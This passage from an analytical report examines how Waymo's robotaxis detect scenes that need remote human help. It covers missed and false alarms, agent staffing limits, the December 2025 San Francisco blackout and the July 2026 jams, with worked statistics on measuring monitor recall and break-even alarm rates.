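| School buses, fall 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Cars drove on too early |
| School bus, January 2026 | It stopped and had doubts | Yes | The agent's answer was wrong |
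| Ambulance, March 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | A police officer moved the car |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Not reported | The car slowed and drove in |

In the January case in Austin, a human agent gave the wrong answer. NTSB found that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four others passed the bus before the agent replied "No", and one more followed the Waymo car past it. The preliminary report does not explain the agent's mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether delayed images were to blame, but a delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain it, since the bus stood there long enough for four vehicles to pass. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman mentions another Waymo mishap, in which a remote assistant had supplied the color of a traffic light.

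The earlier school-bus cases had a different cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped or slowed for buses with flashing lights, then moved off too early because the software determined that the cars might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The error appeared with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The report does not mention any uncertainty in the software or any call to a remote agent. If the software's uncertainty was low, an uncertainty monitor would have detected nothing. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 17, eight weeks before the January incident.

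In the flood case, too, the car had recognized the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt. An anomaly benchmark would count this scene as a success because the car detected the water. The car failed in its response, when it could have stopped at the water's edge and waited for an agent. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads where such flooding was likely.

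Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a robotaxi that stopped sideways during a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance. A police officer contacted Waymo through a QR code on the car and drove it into a garage. The article does not say whether the car had already called an agent, so readers cannot tell whether the delay came from the car or from the remote center. The stop would count as an immobilization in California, but the January school-bus incident would not.

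Calculations of field recall should exclude some dangerous scenes because remote help could not have prevented the harm. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked for a child but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Remote advice could hardly have arrived in time to prevent the collision, so counting the moment before it as a missed request would be misleading. The car did need help afterward, and according to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

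These cases became public because something went visibly wrong. They show that each step can fail, but not how often.

### Why test scores may not hold on the road

Many test anomalies are artificial. An object pasted into a photograph can have unnatural edges or lighting, and a detector may respond to those instead of the object. Adejumo and colleagues based 42 of their 112 scenarios on documented incidents, including the flood and a school-bus case, but generated all the clips with a video model. Reviewers checked that each clip showed the intended object and action, and the researchers regenerated or dropped those that failed. This screening probably removed some of the ambiguity of real scenes, but generated video can also contain flaws that make a scene harder to interpret, so the net effect on recall is uncertain.

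Anomalies are also far more common in tests than on roads. They make up 110 of the 235 clips in that study's main comparison. This does not distort recall directly, but a fleet meets so many harmless scenes that it may need a stricter threshold than the test used. A monitor with a stricter threshold catches fewer anomalies, as happened with Fertig and colleagues' monitor for tracked objects.

A monitor's recall also depends on whether the test counts frames or events. Suppose a set of recordings contains ten hazards, one in view for 60 seconds and the other nine for 4 seconds each. At ten frames a second, that makes 960 frames with a hazard. A monitor that flags every frame of the long event and misses the other nine events has a recall of 62.5% per frame but only 10% per event. Counting events can also overstate a monitor's performance if an alarm at any point in the event counts, because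 the alarm may come after the last moment for safe braking. For remote help, a test should count an event as caught only if the alarm left enough lead time.

The 235 clips come from 15 families of similar scenes, but the published confidence intervals treat the clips as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. In the variant with hand-picked cutoff times, Adejumo and colleagues found that 21 of the 42 errors came from a single family, which showed a mural. Without that family, accuracy would have been 90% instead of 82%.

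Developers can also tune a system to the test without meaning to. FPR95 uses the test anomalies to set the threshold, which a company cannot do for anomalies its cars have yet to meet. A threshold that catches 95% of the objects in one dataset may catch far fewer in another. Choosing a model by its test score has a similar effect. Adejumo and colleagues compared eight models on 72 clips and selected the one that most often predicted the right action from the early part of the clip. It was right on 31 clips, and the runner-up on 30. If each of eight models had a 40% chance of being right on any clip and their errors were independent, the best score on 72 clips would average about 48% through luck. Testing the selected model on new scenes would remove that advantage.

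### How a company could find its misses

To measure misses, a company needs a list of scenes in which its cars needed help, compiled without relying on the cars' own requests.

The most direct way to measure how well a car catches rare scenes is to stage them. Testers can lay a dummy in the road or have an actor direct traffic with unusual gestures, then record whether the car asks for help and how much time is left to respond. If the remote agents do not know which requests are staged, testers can also assess their answers. But staging covers only scenes that testers have imagined, and a quiet test track may be easier than a busy street.

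Developers can reuse real scenes by replaying logs. They run a new version of the software on old recordings and check whether the alarm comes in time. A recording of the flooded road, for example, could test every future release. Replay is less useful for checking what follows the alarm, because the recording doesn't show what the cameras would have seen if the new software had braked earlier. A simulator can fill in the missing views, but this makes part of the scene artificial again.

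A company can also run a new monitor silently, so that it records alarms but does not affect the car. Reviewers look at the alarms for which the car never asked for help. If the company runs two monitors, it can use the overlap between them to estimate how many scenes both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm that monitor A found 40 scenes in which a car needed help, monitor B found 30, and 24 of these were the same. Monitor A therefore caught 24 of B's 30 scenes, or 80%. If the monitors' misses are independent, A also caught about 80% of all such scenes, so the total is about 50. Together the monitors found 46, so both missed about four.

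That independence is doubtful when two monitors share cameras or a perception model. If fog or an unfamiliar object causes both to miss a scene, the estimate of the total will be too low and their recall will look too high. Evidence from outside the car is better for this purpose. Some school buses, including the one in the January incident, carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, but there is usually no such recording of a flooded road or a trapped pedestrian.

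Human review of ordinary driving can find misses that no monitor flagged, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose a company has 100,200 short recordings without a request for help. It reviews all 200 that contain hard braking and finds 12 misses. It also reviews a random 1% of the other 100,000 and finds one miss. Each recording in that sample stands for 100, so the estimated total is 112 misses, 100 of which come from a single recording. A precise estimate needs a much larger random sample, but the company would have counted only 12 misses if it had reviewed only the hard-braking recordings.

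Waymo found its first known school-bus error of fall 2025 through what NHTSA's recall report calls field monitoring. The error led to no citation. Engineers identified the underlying behavior in October, while analyzing a rise in such events. The report does not describe how the monitoring works or what share of errors it finds.

### What a test without misses can show

Suppose a company tests 300 independent scenes and the cars get useful help in time in every one. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not rates just below that.

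For any number of scenes n, the upper limit p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n.

| Independent scenes without a miss | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 scenes would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. Even a 1% miss rate can mean many misses for a large fleet. If Waymo's cars needed help once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), four million miles a week would include about 4,000 such scenes, and about 40 of them would be missed.

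The calculation also assumes that the scenes are independent. If the 300 scenes are 20 variations on each of 15 situations, and the car handles either all the variations of a situation or none, the company has only 15 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 18%. The scenes must also be a random sample of those the fleet meets, which staged scenes are not. The result applies only to the software version tested. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced an error around school buses that Waymo had not seen in earlier versions, so a perfect record in July would have been poor evidence of how the cars would perform in September.

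## What false alarms cost a fleet

Suppose a car needs remote help once in every 100 hours of driving and its monitor scores the scene once a second. The monitor produces 360,000 scores for each time the car needs help. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per second, about 3,600 of those scores trigger false alarms, so even if the monitor never misses, only about one alarm in 3,600 is real.

Most of these alarms don't have to reach a human. If a billboard keeps the score above the threshold for ten seconds, software can merge the ten alarms into one event. The car can then recheck the scene from closer or with another sensor. If the car requests help, it can withdraw the request once the doubt clears. The table uses invented shares to show the effect of each step.

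| Stage | False alarms per real need | False alarms per car and hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every second above the threshold | 3,600 | 36 |
| Alarms merged, ten to an event | 360 | 3.6 |
| Rechecking clears 90% of events | 36 | 0.36 |
| Car withdraws 80% of requests before an agent answers | 7 | 0.07 |

Merging alarms has few drawbacks, but it can hide a second hazard. The software needs to merge by place or cause as well as by time, so that a pedestrian who steps out while the billboard alarm is still active is treated as a separate event. Rechecking adds delay, as CUSUM does, and will sometimes dismiss a real need for help along with the false alarms. The last step resembles what Waymo reports, which is that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

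### How many requests 70 agents can answer

In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles a week, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time. That is about 42.3 million agent-seconds a week (70 × 168 × 3,600), or at most about 10.6 agent-seconds per mile.

The real allowance is lower because the 70 include the Event Response Team, whose members also coordinate with emergency services and handle the aftermath of collisions. Agents also need some idle time, or every new request would have to wait for an earlier one to finish. The table shows how far apart requests would have to be, on average, for different handling times and idle shares.

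| Agent time per request | No idle time | 30% idle | 50% idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1.4 miles | 2.0 miles | 2.8 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 4.0 miles | 5.7 miles |
| 60 seconds | 5.7 miles | 8.1 miles | 11.3 miles |
| 3 minutes | 17 miles | 24 miles | 34 miles |

These are limits on what the staff could handle, and they do not show how often Waymo's cars request help. Handling times are also unknown. A yes-or-no question may take a few seconds, while drawing a path around a blocked lane could take minutes.

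If all 3,000 cars were driving and each made one false request an hour, the 70 agents would have 84 seconds for each request, with no time left for real needs. At 30 seconds per request, false requests would take up all the time of 25 agents. At the same rate of one false alarm per hour, the best anticipation model in the BATON benchmark caught only 2% of takeovers. In the first table, the unmerged alarms would keep 900 agents busy, the merged events 90, and the events left after rechecking nine.

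The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 1,330 miles per car. At an assumed average of 15 mph, each car drives for about 89 hours on average, only a little over half the week. But demand for rides has peaks, so agents must be able to handle the hours when most of the cars are out.

The February ratio is also out of date. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November 2026. With 70 agents, a fleet that size would have 56 seconds of agent time per vehicle-hour instead of 84, though Waymo has probably hired more agents since February.

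Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis, disclosed more about its cars' requests for remote help than any company does today. In November 2023, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban settings. The company told CNBC that a car started a session every four to five miles and that there was roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. At that ratio, helping each car 2–4% of the time would have kept agents busy 30–80% of the time. The true share may have been lower, because Vogt added that the cars resolved many sessions before a human looked at them.

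Waymo has 43 cars per agent, a leaner ratio than Cruise had. Its cars may well need less help than Cruise's did, but the published numbers do not prove it. At 15 mph, 10.6 agent-seconds per mile is 4.4% of driving time, which is above Cruise's range.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, and for the first few hours its cars treated them as four-way stops without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation checks rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer.

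The delay mattered because the cars are designed to wait for the answer. Some stood at dark intersections, on streets that were already jammed, until an agent responded. Others stopped in the middle of an intersection, Fortune reported, and drivers had to swerve around them. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots. Some had been returning since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at Waymo's own facilities. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

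Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's two-minute definition of a stoppage event. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on, and in the rest, staff or emergency crews retrieved it. The count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, so not all the stops were at dark signals. That day, the fleet drove through more than 7,000 dark signals.

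City officials described the consequences at a hearing on March 2, 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

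The overload also affected the phone line that police and firefighters use to get a stalled car moved. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city called the line 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared that wait with the 30 seconds he said state law requires.

Koopman told Fortune that the stalls were a failure of operational management, not software. The evidence mostly supports this, at least if "software" means perception. The cars recognized the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them, so a better anomaly detector would not have helped. The problems were the rule for when to ask for help and the decision to keep waiting. Many of the requests were probably false alarms, meaning the car would have crossed safely without an answer. Waymo has not published how often an agent told a car to stay put, so nobody outside the company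 can say how many.

Afterwards, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars inside it send fewer confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. On December 20, Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after requests surged, partly because it did not want to cancel trips in progress and partly because the utility's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic.

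### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

A remote center with ten agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If requests arrive at an average of ten a minute, the agents are idle half the time. If the cars' problems are also unrelated, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once in ten hours, and the agents will quickly catch up.

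Suppose a power failure causes 300 of the 600 requests to arrive within five minutes. The agents answer 100 of them in that time, leaving 200 waiting. If agents take requests in order, a car that asks at the end of the five minutes will wait ten minutes for an answer. The other 300 requests arrive over the remaining 55 minutes, and the backlog takes about 14 minutes to clear. The agents are still idle for half the hour, so hourly averages would not show the shortage.

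This becomes harder to notice as a fleet grows. When requests are independent, the typical random variation in demand falls from about a third of the average at ten requests a minute to about 3% at 1,000 a minute. A growing company can therefore serve more cars per agent without increasing ordinary waiting times. Requests during a blackout don't average out like this, because the same event affects every car in the area. Waymo said its confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages, which fits this explanation.

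If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would have needed about six minutes to answer them. Cars that crossed several dark intersections could have rejoined the queue at each one. If one pool of agents serves every city, a blackout in San Francisco can also delay the answer to a car in Phoenix.

At the hearing, Mahmood called for a workforce that can expand in emergencies. In the example, doubling the staff after the first five minutes would clear the backlog in about six minutes instead of 14, but ten more trained people would have to be at their desks within those five minutes. Marking the blackout region instead reduces the number of requests, because a single human judgment about the district replaces hundreds of separate answers about its intersections. However, this works only for causes that someone has foreseen, so it may not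 help with the next surge.

### Which car to answer first

Until Waymo published its explanation three days after the blackout, outsiders could only guess at the cause of the traffic jams. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered possible explanations that he labeled as speculation. The outage might have cut the wireless link between the cars and the agents, or the cars might have rejected every option the agents offered. He also suggested a weakness he had observed across the industry in the systems that assess, rank, queue, assign and reassign requests when there are too many for the staff. He argued that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of agents alone would explain.

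Waymo's account confirms the backlog but doesn't describe how the company managed it. Waymo's later changes lend some support to Smith's suggestion, since they include what SFCTA calls a triage-type system for prioritizing operational problems.

Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others, so an agent may need to free particular cars first. For example, five cars might be waiting for confirmation in a single lane at a dark traffic signal, with one agent who takes 30 seconds to answer each. If the agent answers them in the order they asked and the front car asked last, the lane stays blocked for two and a half minutes. The other four cars can't move until then, and their answers may be out of date by the time they can. Answering the front car first opens the lane after 30 seconds. To do this, the system has to know the cars' relative positions, but Smith suspects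 that some companies treat each car as independent.

A good ranking would also consider what the car is blocking. A car in front of a fire station should come before one in a parking space, even if the parked car has waited longer. The novelty or uncertainty score that triggered the alarm is of little use for this because it measures how strange the scene is, not how much harm waiting would cause.

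### The jams of July 4, 2026

Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco again after the Independence Day fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with growing traffic and crowds even before the show and had become stuck in travel lanes. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the event, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

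Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travelers and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some cars drove off once the traffic cleared. Others ran out of charge while idling, and crews towed them away.

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) treats the episode as confirmation of what the city had seen during the blackout. Each event did have a single cause that affected many cars in one place. But neither the mayor's letter, as reported, nor Waymo's statements mention a surge in requests or slow answers from agents, so there is no good evidence that the same mechanism was at work. Cars stuck in a jam could have triggered many requests through a timeout, but agents could have done little to help, since advice can't open a blocked road or charge a battery.

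The president of the local firefighters' union described a third possibility to KQED, in which several Waymo cars are driving in a line and all stop when the first one gets confused. This can happen even if the remote center is fully staffed and receives only one request for help.

Whatever the mechanism, both events hurt the company politically. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that by the end of July, Lurie, who had promoted robotaxis as good for the city, was backing a bill in Congress to regulate them.

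### A break-even rate from robot arms

A false-alarm rate is too high when the needless responses cost more than the useful ones save. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, turned this into a formula for a robot that can respond to an alarm by stopping, resetting and starting its task again. In slightly simplified notation, the break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d·c·(T − t) / (R + C)

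Here p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, and d is the share of those failures that raise an alarm. Each time step costs c, a failed run lasts T steps, and the alarm comes at step t, so the numerator is the time saved by ending failures early. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm. R is the cost of the reset minus the time saved by cutting short a run that would have succeeded, and C is the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful runs that raise an alarm.

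The researchers tested the formula on simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful run at 0.1. With the first model, 13.7% of runs failed, always by running out of time at step 220. A simple monitor that counted the steps since the arm last made progress caught 87.9% of these failures, at step 133 on average. It saved 0.079 resets per failure, while each false alarm cost 1.24. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 0.159 × 0.079/1.24, or about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without the monitor. With the second model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate 7.04%.

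Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would save time overall only if it raised false alarms in less than 2.8–3.3% of successful runs with the first model and 2.0–2.4% with the second. These limits are low because catching a failure immediately saves at most 23% of the time a reset takes, so one false alarm can cancel the time saved by almost six such catches.

That is also why the 2.0–3.3% limit should not be applied to driving. In these tests a missed failure wastes a little time, whereas a missed need for help on the road can block an ambulance or injure someone. A false alarm forces the robot to restart completely, while a car may lose only a few seconds. The tests involved no vehicles, remote humans or physical robots, and the researchers chose the penalty for each error instead of measuring its effects in operation.

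The reasoning behind the formula does carry over. When real needs are rare, a fleet breaks even if the value of catching one equals the total cost of the false requests that come with it. With seven false requests per real need, as in the last row of the first table, asking is worthwhile if one catch is worth more than seven needless calls, which it almost certainly is. With 3,600 false requests per real need, at 30 seconds per call, agents would spend 30 hours on them for each real need. That might be reasonable for preventing a serious injury, but not for working out which lane some cones close.

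The response to an alarm matters as much as the detector. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the reset with a scripted recovery movement, the added penalty for acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor clearly beat doing nothing on the two main tests. A car has less disruptive responses too, such as slowing down, so a fleet can tolerate many more false alarms if only a few of them lead to a call.

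A monitor's false-alarm rate in use can also be far from its target. In the same tests, one monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on new tasks. A remote center staffed for the 5% rate would have received about five times as many false requests as it had planned for.

### Needless stops in traffic

If a car stops before it asks for help, a false alarm can hold up traffic as well as take up an agent's time. If 3,000 cars each make one false request an hour and wait 20 seconds in a traffic lane for the answer, on average about 17 of them will be stopped in traffic at any moment. That may be tolerable if they are spread across several large cities, but not if they are all on the same street.

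*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gathers public reports of stops that caused harm without a collision. In San Francisco, unplanned stops blocked buses and streetcars, and about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach in 2023. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Those stops look like the right response to real danger, but the cars stopped in the wrong places. The reports seldom include what triggered a stop, so they can't be used to count how many were due to false alarms.

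According to the survey, stopping relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary car. This is reasonable on a quiet street, but less so at a fire, where crews have to act within seconds. Stopping can also increase the danger from traffic behind, as in the earlier simulations of a car that loses its remote connection.

In SAE's taxonomy, a Level 4 system reaches a safe state on its own, while a Level 3 system relies on a human as its fallback. Smith argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label for regulators and the public to use if a car waiting for an answer simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't. On this view, some of the Waymo cars that waited for agents at dark signals were not behaving like Level 4 vehicles at the time.

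### Agents who stop looking carefully

If an agent sees 36 needless requests for every real one, approving every plan without looking would be right 97% of the time. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms respond more slowly or ignore them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Remote agents could plausibly develop the same habit, especially if their task is to approve plans the car proposes. But operators have not published how often their agents answer wrongly, or whether accuracy falls as needless requests increase, so this effect has not been established for robotaxis.

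The unexplained wrong answer about the school bus in Austin may or may not be an example. Interiano describes 12-hour shifts for remote specialists at Aurora, with breaks away from the workstation, training in managing fatigue, and limits on personal devices and conversation. The breaks, training and limits deal with tiredness and distraction, but they wouldn't necessarily help a well-rested specialist who has learned from experience that the answer is nearly always yes.

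A needless request can also introduce an error. If agents get one answer in 1,000 wrong (a made-up rate for illustration), 3,000 false requests an hour would lead to three wrong answers an hour, all sent to cars that would have handled the scene correctly alone. The driving system can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in Austin.

A company could measure the problem by mixing old requests with known answers into the agents' queue. If the correct answer to most of these test requests is "no", agents will also see more cases they should reject, which may keep them attentive. The tests also take up agents' time, so they should run in quiet hours, not during a blackout.

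### The case for asking too often

Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, defends frequent requests by arguing that a car that can't request help when its confidence is low will either freeze or proceed with more confidence than it should. Miller also argues that every difficult case a car resolves becomes training data, which makes later requests unnecessary.

The argument is strongest early in a deployment. If 100 cars each make one false request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds, agents spend 50 minutes an hour on them, less than one person's work. In return, the company learns which scenes are hard for its software and whether the software's proposed responses were right. The company also has little evidence yet about misses, so a low threshold for requesting help is a sensible precaution. Waymo set up its confirmation checks at dark signals for this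 reason, and Vogt saw little benefit in reducing Cruise's requests much further because human review was useful in some situations.

As the fleet grows, the same rate of requests takes more agents, from 25 at 3,000 cars to 37 at 4,488, while the company learns much less from the thousandth confirmation of a dark traffic signal than from the tenth. A rule that was cautious for a small fleet can become a hazard in a large one if nobody revisits it. Waymo acknowledged this after the blackout, when it said it was refining the checks to match its current scale.

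A fleet can use its logs to help decide when to retire a check. Suppose agents have confirmed the car's plan 3,000 times at dark signals and never changed it. If the cases are independent and the agents were paying attention, the fleet can be 95% confident that the check is useful less than 0.1% of the time. Both conditions are doubtful, because most of the cases could come from a few outages and an inattentive agent would produce the same record.

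Retiring the check also removes whatever protection it gave in unusual cases. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where a four-way stop was the wrong rule. Rivers reported that Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November 2026 over two faults, one of which was that cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. That fault may be unrelated to the changes made after the blackout, but a car that crosses dark intersections without requesting help needs to recognize an officer's signals reliably, or at least request help when it can't.
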